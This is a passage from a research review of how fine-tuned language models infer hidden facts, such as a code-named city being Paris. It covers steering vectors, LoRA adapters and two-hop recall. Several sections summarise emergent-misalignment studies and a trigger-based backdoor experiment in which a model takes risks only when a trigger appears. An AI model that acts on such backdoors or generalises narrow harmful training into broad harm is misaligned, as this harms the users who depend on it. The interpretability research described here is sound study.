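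Experiments that change the training algorithm also support the theory. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes optimisers that Zielinski and colleagues built to suppress gradient directions supported by few examples. These optimisers greatly reduced the gap between training and test performance, even when many labels were wrong. The paper also describes stiffness, which Fort and colleagues define as the dot product of two examples' loss gradients. When stiffness is positive, a small gradient step on one example also lowers the loss on the other. Measuring stiffness on documents about City 50337 would directly test whether a Lima document and a Tokyo document push the weights in similar directions.

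*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that this reasoning holds only at the very beginning of training, while the model still gets most examples wrong. Once the model gets the ordinary examples right, a small number of difficult ones dominate the gradient. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept part of this. They say that as the model fits some examples, the gradients of those examples become negligible, so fewer examples drive the updates and overfitting begins.

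The objection probably matters less for the Locations experiment, because GPT-3.5 went through the data only once. But it does apply near the end of training, once the model gives roughly the right distances for Paris. The remaining errors then come mostly from the added noise and from cities that the model misplaces, and they don't point towards any shared concept.

### A bias towards shared structure

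Agreement between gradients explains the direction of the early steps, but many different solutions may fit the data by the end of training. A training algorithm has an implicit bias if it tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others even though the loss doesn't favour them. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how such a bias can produce out-of-context reasoning.

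In one task, every person in the training data has a city, but only some also have a language. The model must infer the language of the others, for example that someone who lives in Paris speaks French. Two forms of a one-layer attention-only model were trained on this task. One has separate output and value matrices, W_O and W_V, and the other has a single matrix, W_OV, in place of their product. The two forms can represent the same functions if the separate matrices are large enough. In an experiment with 80 people and 20 city–language pairs, where one person in four had a known language, both forms reached zero training loss, but only the form with separate matrices reached zero test loss.

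Huang and colleagues prove that training the single matrix leads to the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), while training the separate matrices favours a solution with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). The nuclear norm tends to be small when a few shared patterns explain the whole matrix.

Minimising the Frobenius norm and minimising the nuclear norm can fill in a missing fact differently. A two-by-two table records whether Anna and Bruno live in Paris and whether they speak French. Anna does both, so her row is (1, 1). Bruno lives in Paris, but the data omit his language, so his row is (1, x). The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + x², and minimising it gives x = 0, which leaves Bruno with no language. The squared nuclear norm is 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|, and minimising it gives x = 1, so Bruno's row matches Anna's and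 he is recorded as speaking French.

The margin is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds a wrong one's. In the full problem, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has a margin of at least √(m_train/m_test) or 1, whichever is smaller, for the people whose language the model never saw. Here m_train and m_test are the numbers of people per city with and without a known language. In the experiment above, this lower bound is √(1/3), or about 0.58. With the single matrix, the margin over the other languages is exactly zero.

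Applying this to hidden cities takes some care. No code name in the Locations data appears with both its distances and its real name, so the fine-tuning data contain no equivalent of Anna. Pretraining would have to supply one, since it taught the model both where Paris is and what people eat there. The theorem also concerns a one-layer model with fixed attention, trained from scratch until its weights settle into a stable direction, whereas GPT-3.5 was a large pretrained model fine-tuned for fewer than 800 updates.

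A LoRA adapter changes the weights by a product of two matrices, BA, so it resembles the model with separate matrices and plausibly has a similar bias toward a few shared patterns. A single steering vector doesn't have this bias, because a matrix with only one row or column has equal nuclear and Frobenius norms. Wang and colleagues got out-of-context reasoning from steering vectors too, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

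Huang and colleagues' experiments on real language models bear more directly on existing concepts. They fine-tuned five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented people, giving every person a city but only a fifth of them a language. One version used true pairs, such as Paris and French, and another shuffled the same cities and languages, so that Paris might go with Japanese. They ranked ten candidate languages for each of the remaining people, with 0 as the best rank. The right answer's average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for the true pairs. For the shuffled pairs it ranged from 0.19 to 4.55, depending on the model, where random ranking would give 4.5.

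To learn the shuffled pairs, a model had to overcome an existing association as well as form a new one, so this comparison alone exaggerates the benefit of prior knowledge. But every model also did better on the true pairs than on arbitrary pairs that contradicted no existing association, such as a sport and a kind of music, so training generalised most easily along connections the models already had.

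The model also often generalised from invented connections, which is why Huang and colleagues see hallucination and generalisation as results of the same mechanism. Gradient descent strengthens an association that fits the training data, whether or not it is true.

### Few numbers, small weights and few steps

A single vector contains thousands of numbers, easily enough to store 500 distances, but later layers would struggle to read them out. They would have to read the Santiago distance from one direction of v and the Sydney distance from another, and pretraining did not require the frozen layers to learn to do that for an arbitrary code name. Small adapters are therefore limited mainly by what the rest of the model can already read. An adapter on every layer has many more ways to build a lookup table.

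Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, can also favour shared solutions. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe it as a constant background force that the gradient overcomes only in directions that many examples support. But Wang and colleagues used no weight decay for their adapters or steering vectors, so the effect doesn't depend on it.

Each steering vector also started as a random vector of length 1. Neither the gradient nor weight decay changes its starting components in directions that don't affect later layers. This may explain some of the low similarity between runs, unless the vectors grew so much in training that their starting values hardly mattered.

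The short training works against memorisation more directly, because each distance came up only five times. A correction that applies only to Santiago can help with at most four more distance questions about the hidden city, whereas a step towards treating that city as Paris helps with nearly all the remaining ones.

### Is the general solution easier to learn?

The most direct test would train a narrow and a general solution on the same data and compare them. Researchers have studied this contrast in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recount that Soligo and colleagues found broad misalignment easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. Soligo and colleagues also reported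 that models trained on different harmful datasets develop very similar misalignment directions in their activations, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

Li and colleagues dispute that all such training leads to one general direction. They found similarities of about 0.8 between models trained on datasets in similar formats, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. The average similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment.

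How far the misalignment spread also depended on the training data. Li and colleagues used the model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning to compare 822 test prompts with the training prompts. The farther a test prompt lay from the average training prompt, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the most strongly correlated layer for each combination. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning advice into code with the same content, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

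For hidden cities, this weakens the idea that a model will learn a general concept whenever the training data is compatible with it. The representation it learns may depend on how the training documents phrase their questions. Training on distances in plain questions might produce a different direction from training on the same distances in a Python file, and only one of those directions might affect answers about food.

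The comparison is imperfect. Training on bad medical advice does not penalise a model for being harmful elsewhere, so a broad change does not increase the training loss. With the hidden-city data, a model that settles on London still incurs some loss because it gets most distances slightly wrong. But the narrow alternative is also much harder to learn for hidden cities, because the model would have to memorise hundreds of separate distances.

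A matching experiment could train two steering vectors to the same distance loss, penalising one of them for changing the model's answers about the city's name, country and food. If the penalised vector had to be longer, or lost accuracy faster under small random changes, the general solution would be the easier one for distances too.

### Can memorisation get there first?

The model may not reach the concept of Paris even if the gradient pushes it in that direction. The gradient is the error times the response, so it shrinks in every direction as the errors shrink. If the adapter memorises the training distances first, the errors disappear and the gradient stops pushing the model towards Paris.

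Chatterjee and Zielinski's linear model can be extended to show when this happens. If each example's own feature is k times as strong as the shared one, the memorised share of each answer is k²/(n + k²), where n is the number of examples. For 500 examples, this is the earlier 0.2% when k = 1, but about half when k = 22. In a language model, k would be large if the adapter could easily learn a response to "City 50337 and Santiago" but could only weakly activate the concept of Paris. This may be why Wang and colleagues' adapters on every layer failed on the identity questions, and why Park's small models could use new cities only for distances.

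A model can also learn a shared pattern other than the one researchers expected. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes fine-tuning one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name sports teams from coastal US states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative. On nine political questions, both models' answers shifted from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and showed no clear political leaning.

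Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoids. The gradient argument would predict this, because every example in both datasets rewards a definite preference, whereas a political leaning barely helps predict a team's name. The models could also have memorised many of the answers, since each dataset had fewer than 100 examples and was repeated four times. Both fine-tuned models were less coherent than the original, so some of the change may be noise.

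The Locations data are much more closely connected to the hidden concept, since every distance depends on where Paris is. But Treutlein and colleagues tested the names only after training, so their results don't show whether the model identified Paris before or after it had learned most of the distances. Saving a copy of the model every 50 updates and asking each copy to name City 50337 would show whether the name appears while the distance errors are still falling.

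## What does fine-tuning change, and is it the model's own representation of the city?

If gradient descent settles on a concept the model already has, researchers should be able to find that concept in what fine-tuning changed. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* looked for it by repeating several of the tasks on Gemma 3 12B. It found that fine-tuning often adds nearly the same vector to the activations, whatever the text, which is a much simpler change than the model's new abilities suggest.

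### One layer against all layers

Each layer of Gemma has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The MLP block expands the activation with two matrices, the up and gate projections, and then compresses the result with a third, the down projection. Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLP blocks only. One version adapted all three matrices in every layer. The other adapted only the down projection of a single layer and had less than a hundredth as many trainable parameters.

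The risk task trains the model to always take the risky option in invented choices, or always the safe one, then tests whether it describes itself as risk-seeking or cautious. A backdoor variant trains the model to take risks only when the prompt contains a trigger, then asks the model whether it has one. The other two tasks are Functions and Locations, with the important change that each model learned about a single hidden city, whereas GPT-3.5 had to distinguish between five.

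| Task | Best single layer | Out-of-context result with one layer | Out-of-context result with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | 22 | Strong from about layer 20 to 30 | Equally strong |
| The function 3x + 2 | 2 | High accuracy through the early and early-middle layers | Negligible |
| Tokyo | 15 | Clearly above zero, but only around layers 14 to 16 | Negligible |

The larger adapter did no better on the risk task and failed almost completely on the two tasks with a code name. Wang and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the single-layer adapter does better because it avoids overfitting, but they did not test this.

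In Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the fine-tuned models handled new examples of the training task almost perfectly, yet did worse than the original model when asked about the trigger. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the task in a way that didn't carry over to questions about it, rather than overfitting to particular examples. The all-layer Tokyo adapter might have done the same. This could be tested by checking its distances to cities that were not in its training data. If those distances were accurate, memorised answers could not explain its failure to name Tokyo. It might instead have learned a position for the code name without linking it to any known city.

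The comparison also changed both the number of layers and the choice of matrices. An adapter on all three matrices of layer 15 alone would show which change matters.

### What the adapter adds

At token i, the adapter adds a vector δᵢ to the output of the MLP block. Up to a constant factor, δᵢ = BAxᵢ, where xᵢ is the input to the down projection. Because the adapter has rank 64, these vectors could point in many directions, depending on the token.

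Wang and colleagues measured δᵢ in the best layer for each task, at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They left out the earliest tokens, where the vectors are sometimes unusually long. In the risk, Functions and Locations tasks, almost all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. Two random vectors with 3,840 dimensions, the size of Gemma's activations, would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

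The adapter's output is therefore roughly δᵢ = cᵢu, where u is one fixed direction and cᵢ is a number that depends on the token. Cosine similarity ignores length, and taking absolute values hides the sign, so cᵢ could vary a lot or even change sign between tokens. A true steering vector would have the same cᵢ for every token.

Wang and colleagues tested how much this variation matters by replacing the adapter with a constant vector. They took its direction from either the first principal component of the 20 vectors from a passage (the direction that accounts for most of their variation) or the average of the 20 training-example vectors after scaling each to length 1. They set its length to the average size of the adapter's output along that direction. These vectors also produced out-of-context reasoning in early layers on the function 3x + 2, but less reliably than the adapter did. A constant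 vector therefore reproduces much of the adapter's effect, and the rest presumably comes from the varying cᵢ or from small components outside u.

An adapter trained on distances from Tokyo also changes how the model processes a passage about Nelson. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the same effect in 33 fine-tuned models built from seven originals. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average difference during generation made the fine-tuned models write about their training topic. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained to love cats wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

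They suspect this is a form of overfitting that occurs when all the training examples share a theme. Training only on such examples does not penalise the model for adding the theme everywhere. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of the effect, though in some cases the model learned the intended material less well.

The same reasoning applies to a model trained on a single hidden city. Every training question concerns that city, so a constant push towards Tokyo never leads to a wrong answer in training. With five hidden cities it would fail, because the same push can't make the model link one code name to Paris and another to Lagos. GPT-3.5 must therefore have learned something that depends on the code name, and Gemma's constant vector doesn't show what that was. A simple control would be to ask the Tokyo model about a code name with a number it never saw in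 training. If it still answers "Tokyo", fine-tuning has changed its default city rather than taught it what one particular code name stands for.

### Training a vector directly

Wang and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a vector v, which they added to the output of one MLP block. They trained only v and froze all of Gemma's weights. For Functions and Locations, they added v only at the tokens of the code name, which rules out the changed-default explanation for questions that don't mention the code name. It also means the researchers supplied part of the link themselves, because they chose where to add v and training only had to find its value.

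On the three tasks in the table, the trained vectors did at least as well as the adapters. For Tokyo, they worked only around layers 14 to 16. These results are the best evidence so far that fine-tuning relies on information already in the model. A single added vector can't give the later layers the ability to name a city or recall its country, so the original model must already have been able to turn some activation at those layers into answers about Tokyo.

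Members of the same team had earlier run experiments on the risk task. They extracted a vector from an adapter and added it to the model at one layer at a time. It changed the model's choices and its descriptions of itself at roughly the same layers, so they saw no sign of a separate mechanism for self-description. The cosine similarity between this vector and one trained directly for the same behaviour was only about 0.5.

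Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested the steering-vector account on other models. They trained Gemma 2 and Qwen models to take risks, write insecure code or manipulate a conversation partner into saying a particular word, then asked the models about these habits. A rank-1 adapter on one layer nearly matched a rank-32 adapter on all layers. In the insecure-code task, 85% of answers correctly reflected the habit with the small adapter, 82% with the large one and 87% with a directly trained vector.

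These results show that a very small change is enough, but they are weaker evidence about what a large adapter does when it can write in many directions. A rank-1 adapter can write in only one direction, so its outputs would pass the cosine test automatically. Wang and colleagues' rank-64 adapters could write in up to 64 directions and still used mostly one. Bozoukov and colleagues also did not test hidden cities or functions, where the all-layer adapters failed.

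A constant vector can also have effects that depend on the prompt. In the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues always added the vector at the last token, yet the model took risks only when the trigger was present. They think attention explains this. At each token, the model compares a query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies more information from the tokens whose keys match better. The added vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries in all layers from some point onward, the trigger could lose its effect.

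### Is the learned vector the obvious one?

The obvious choice of v for London is the model's average activation at the word "London" minus its activation at the code name, which is the difference that worked in early layers.

That success is less informative than it seems. Adding the difference gives

h_code + (h_London − h_code) = h_London,

so the later layers receive roughly what they would have received had the prompt said "London". It would be surprising if they didn't then answer questions about London. The layer matters because the model needs enough later layers to look up facts about the city. The experiment shows that a suitable vector exists, but not that fine-tuning finds it.

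The learned vectors were very different from the obvious ones. Wang and colleagues report low cosine similarity between the two for tasks with a code name, but their published figure covers only the Functions task. In that figure, a vector learned for one function was no closer to that function's obvious vector than to those of other functions. Vectors learned for the same function in five training runs were also dissimilar to one another. Both results are evidence against each run having found the same vector with a little noise.

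Researchers can also interpret a vector by comparing it with the vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, as the model does with its final activation to make a prediction. The ten tokens closest to the safety vector extracted from an adapter included "lowering", "cautious" and Chinese, Kannada and Russian words for reducing, but also "clarinet". The tokens closest to the Tokyo vector included "teger", "URI" and "engender".

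The cosines of these matches are weak evidence by themselves. Gemma has about 262,000 tokens, and if their vectors pointed evenly in all directions, a random vector's best match would have a cosine of about 0.07. The best match had a cosine of 0.072 for Tokyo and 0.08 for safety. The safety list is still informative because so many of its tokens share a meaning, but the Tokyo list looks much like what a random vector would produce.

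The Tokyo vector may still be meaningful to the model. It acts at layer 15, long before the model produces a word, and later layers may respond to it in ways that a direct comparison with output tokens can't reveal. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning found a direction that simply means "Tokyo".

### How different vectors can have the same effect

Suppose the model's answers change in proportion to small changes in the activation. Adding v then changes the answers by Jv, where J is a matrix describing how strongly each answer responds to each component of the activation. Adding v + n changes them by Jv + Jn. If Jn is close to zero, v and v + n have nearly the same effect, even if n is long, provided the changes are still small enough for the answers to respond in proportion.

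A small example has an activation with three components and two answers, the distances to Lima and Tokyo in kilometres:

J = [100, 1, 0; −60, 0, 1].

In the first row, the distance to Lima rises by 100 km per unit of the first component and by 1 km per unit of the second. The second row gives the corresponding rates for Tokyo. Both distances depend mostly on the first component.

| Added vector | Cosine similarity with a | Change for Lima | Change for Tokyo |
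|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 3, 0) | 1 | +103 km | −60 km |
| b = (1, 0, 3) | 0.10 | +100 km | −57 km |
| c = (0, 3, 0) | 0.95 | +3 km | 0 km |

Vectors a and b have nearly the same effect despite their low cosine similarity, because their difference, n = (0, −3, 3), changes each distance by only 3 km. Vector c is very similar to a but has almost no effect. So cosine similarity, whether high or low, can be a poor guide to whether two vectors have similar effects, and comparing the effects Ja and Jb would be better.

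If each training run produces the same useful part r plus its own leftover part of length |n|, and the leftovers are at right angles to r and to each other, the cosine similarity between two runs is |r|²/(|r|² + |n|²). When the leftovers are three times as long as r, the similarity is 0.1, as in the example.

The trained vectors plausibly have long leftovers, because Wang and colleagues used a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each component's gradient by its recent size. Even components that barely affect the loss can therefore move a long way, and where they end up depends on random differences between runs. "London" is a word and "City 12345" contains a string of digits, so the two differ in more than what they refer to, and the obvious vector has leftovers too.

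*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument in general form. Under the linear approximation, if J sends some directions to zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and testing outputs cannot show which one is the true representation. In a real model, J probably sends few directions exactly to zero, since it has far more outputs than inputs. But many directions may have effects too small to notice, which would cause the same problem in practice.

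The test used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with two vectors for each of five traits, such as formality and politeness. One vector was the average difference between contrasting prompts, and the other was the main direction of variation in the activations. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. The traits measured in the outputs nonetheless differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation between the two vectors.

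Two ineffective vectors would also produce similar outputs, so this comparison is most informative where steering clearly changed the trait. Such a change is easier to see in the hidden-city experiments if a model names Tokyo after steering but couldn't before.

The argument doesn't settle whether the vectors converge on anything inside the model. J depends on the question as well as the activation, so two vectors that produce the same answers about distances might produce different answers about food. If vectors from several runs all produce the right name, country and food, their differences must have very little effect on the circuits behind all of these answers. That would be good evidence of a shared effect, but the vectors could still produce it through different intermediate steps, only some of which use the representation that the word "Tokyo" activates.

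### Why other fine-tunes seem to agree more

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) found that misalignment directions were mostly very similar across different training datasets. By contrast, similarities were low for hidden functions even when the training task was identical.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers obtained the vectors. Soligo and colleagues averaged a model's activations over many answers and took differences. The resulting direction reflects what happens inside the model as it answers, and features specific to one answer tend to average out. Wang and colleagues used an optimiser to learn vectors to add to the model. This optimisation put no pressure on the vectors to lose components that later layers ignore, whereas averaging over answers often removes them.

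A fairer comparison would apply Soligo and colleagues' method to hidden cities. Researchers could train several vectors for Tokyo at layer 15, run the model on many questions with each vector, and average the resulting change in what the later layers add to the residual stream. They would have to leave out the injected vector itself, because the residual stream carries it forward unchanged unless a later layer cancels it. If the averages were similar for all the vectors, different vectors would be leading to the same internal state.

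Even the agreement among misaligned models is limited. Li and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.46 between a model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on the same advice rewritten as code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a medical-advice model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%. The insecure-code direction therefore did not capture whatever the two models had in common.

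Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested for a shared mechanism by replacing parts of one model's computation with another's. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked each model's attention heads, the units that copy information within an attention block, by how far each pushed the model in its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing these three heads' outputs in one model with those from another recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred.

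This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a high cosine similarity, because it shows that one model can use what another computes. But the transfer test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consisted of advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions under those conditions.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asked whether fine-tuning uses something the model already had. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers after each of two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Nadaf then used the differences in the model's activations to define a small subspace, which consists of a few directions and their combinations.

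Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing this subspace from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results suggest that fine-tuning worked through a structure the model already had. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what made the behaviour spread. It also covers only one model.

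No one has run a comparable experiment on the hidden cities in Wang and colleagues' work. They found vectors that work, but did not remove the model's existing representation of Tokyo to see whether the vectors stop working.

### Testing whether the model uses its representation of Paris

Researchers could start by looking for neurons that respond to a particular entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons in the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 200 well-known entities, they chose the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts about that entity. Nearly all of these neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

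Reversing the sign of the Obama neuron's output and tripling its size cut a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. The neurons of 131 entities passed this kind of test. Yona and colleagues also took questions the model could answer, replaced the entity's name with "X", and activated that entity's neuron at the "X". The right answer was among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

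The same neuron often responded to different names for one entity, including "Paris" in several languages. A code name that fine-tuning had linked to Paris might behave like another of these names. Researchers could fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on distances from City 50337, check whether the code name activates the Paris neuron, and then suppress that neuron. If the model could no longer answer questions about City 50337 but could still answer questions about other hidden cities, the code name would depend on the same neuron as the real name.

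A negative result would be harder to interpret. Yona and colleagues found weaker effects in the six other models they tested, so a single neuron may not represent an entity in every model. Fine-tuning could also act after the layers that contain the neuron. Gemma's Tokyo vector acts at around layer 15, so if Gemma also recognises cities in its first few layers, the vector must be reproducing the result of that recognition rather than triggering it.

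A swap further along in the model would avoid this problem. In the original model, researchers would find the directions in which activations differ between known cities but stay the same across different sentences about one city. Let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. In the fine-tuned model, they would take the activation h at the code name, in a layer after the injected vector, and replace it with

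h′ = h + P(h_London − h).

The swap gives the code name London's values in the city directions and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers would first have to check that the same swap, applied to the real name, turns answers about Paris into answers about London.

If fine-tuning has linked City 50337 to the model's own representation of Paris, the swap should have the same effect on the code name as on the real name. The model should name London and the United Kingdom, and its average distance answer should rise by about 330 km for Kinshasa and fall by about 150 km for Tokyo. Swapping a random set of directions of the same size should do little. The reverse swap, which gives the activation London's values everywhere except in the city directions, should leave the answers about Paris unchanged. If the first swap failed on the code name but worked on the real name, the learned vector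 would be producing the right answers through some other mechanism.

Success would show that the code name and the real name share a representation, but not whether that representation encodes Paris as a known place or only its position. The directions that distinguish cities probably include some that encode latitude and longitude. Researchers could swap these separately to see whether the model's answers about distance change while the city it names stays the same.

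The scoring also needs care, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. They recorded how activations change when one entity replaces another in a question, then added that change to a different question about the original entity. In one example, the replacement is JDeveloper, a programming tool whose developer is Oracle Corporation and whose programming language is Java. Adding the change recorded in the language question to the developer question should make "Oracle Corporation" more likely.

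In small Qwen and Llama models, the added change removed 45% and 49% of the error from predicting no change. But it mostly reproduced the part of the shift that the two questions share. For example, it could make "Oracle Corporation" more likely as an answer to both questions without making each question favour its own answer. Larger models and other prompt formats gave mixed results.

A swap from Paris to London could look successful for the same reason. It might make British words more likely in every answer without making the model use London's location to calculate distances. Researchers should score each question separately and compare the effect with that of swapping in a third city. Distance questions are particularly useful because a successful swap has to lengthen some distances and shorten others, and a general increase in British words can't do that.

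The swap would also need to cover more conditions than the existing experiments. Wang and colleagues studied one model and trained adapters only on its MLP blocks, so their results don't show what an adapter on the attention blocks would do. Their published layer-by-layer results for Locations cover only Tokyo, whose fame makes it a likely guess for any large city in the region. Running the swap on several hidden cities learned together, including less famous ones such as Ankara, would show whether each code name uses its own city's representation.

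## How does the model answer questions it was never trained on?

Even if fine-tuning has linked "City 50337" to Paris, the model still has to recall a dish associated with Paris. *Connecting the Dots* therefore treats "What is a common food in City 50337?" as a two-hop question, which takes two steps of recall. Researchers call the intermediate step, here Paris or France, the bridge entity.

### From the code name to a dish

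If the existing-concept explanation is right, the model processes the food question in roughly three stages:

1. At the last token of "City 50337", the weights that fine-tuning changed add a vector to the residual stream, and later layers treat the result much as they would treat "Paris".
2. MLP blocks in the middle layers respond by adding what the model knows about Paris, such as its country and its cooking.
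3. At the end of the question, attention heads copy over the attribute that the question asks for, and the last layers turn it into a word.

Nobody has traced how GPT-3.5 computes its answer to this question, but Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied a similar question in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese.

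The parts of the network that work together on such an answer are called extractive structures. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the prompt into an input that retrieves the fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved city into a language. To find the informative components, researchers estimated how much more strongly the original model would favour the right answer if it received the fine-tuned weights of only one component. The effect was concentrated in early and middle MLP blocks at the "John Doe" tokens. The downstream components were late MLP blocks and attention heads at the last token of the question, which fits the three-stage account.

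John Doe's city was stated outright in training, but Paris was not. The John Doe experiment therefore shows how a model uses a new link, but not how it could infer one from distances.

### Why the link has to come first

Each token passes through the layers once, in order. As Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, if layer 20 supplies the bridge entity but the model stores facts about that entity in layer 10, the model identifies the entity too late to look up those facts. Attention can't send the information back to an earlier layer, because it only reads what other tokens carried into the same layer. A model that writes the bridge entity, such as "Paris", before answering avoids the problem, because the word then enters the first layer as a new token.

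If the model stored each of the two facts in one randomly chosen layer, they would be in the wrong order half the time. With two copies of each in random layers, the model would fail to answer only if both copies of the fact about Paris came before both copies of the link, which would happen one time in six.

Feng and colleagues tested how much order matters by freezing some layers during fine-tuning. In one dataset, the new fact supplied the bridge, as with John Doe's city. In the other, it supplied the answer. The model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 is best.

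| Frozen layers | New fact supplies the bridge | New fact supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model still recalled the trained facts perfectly when either set of layers was frozen. A model can therefore learn a fact in layers where it doesn't help answer a particular two-hop question. Similarly, if fine-tuning changed only the late layers, the model might learn the distances from a hidden city, City 50337, but still be unable to name a local dish.

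If the argument is right, an added vector should also work up to the depth where the model starts to recall facts about the city, and fail in later layers. The results in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* fit this upper limit, since vectors worked in early layers for 3x + 2 and around layers 14 to 16 for Tokyo. But the order of lookups doesn't explain why the Tokyo vector failed before layer 14, when more layers remained for recall. Adding the difference between the real name's and the code name's activations did work in early layers, so perhaps a suitable early vector for Tokyo exists and training didn't find it.

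### Can models recall two facts in a row without writing anything?

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for two-hop recall. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where a model using two-hop recall would first identify the singer and then recall his mother. They checked whether changing the prompt, for example from "Thriller" to "Superstition", moved the activation at the end of the description towards the name Stevie Wonder, and it did in about 70% of cases. They then strengthened that name inside the model, and in about 60% of cases the answer moved towards the one the model gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother.

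Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two unrelated effects that each occurred as often as these did would coincide in 42% of cases, so the average is weak evidence that one step leads to the other. The rate varied widely by question type, though, and exceeded 80% for up to 23% of the 52 types. Larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it.

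A model can also answer such questions correctly by using a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear in the same text. This shortcut isn't available for the food question about City 50337, because the code name had never appeared near the name of any dish.

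Balesni and colleagues excluded shortcuts by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and phrased each question in 30 ways. They also trained the models on two-hop questions about 450 such chains, then tested them on 243 others. The models could recall the separate facts and combine them in writing, but without written reasoning their accuracy stayed at chance. Training Llama 3 to store the first fact in layers 0–12 and the second in layers 12–24 didn't help, so storing the facts in the right order is necessary but not enough.

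Models could, however, combine one invented fact with one from pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language. City 50337 is a similar case, because the model learned the city's link to Paris in fine-tuning but had already learned about French food in pretraining.

Researchers could therefore test how the model links City 50337 to Paris by teaching it in separate documents that Paris hosts an invented festival, then asking which festival City 50337 hosts. If the code name works like another name for Paris, the model should do about as well as when asked about Paris by name. If the model has to recall the link as a separate fact, it should fail, because the question requires combining two newly learned facts.

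### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

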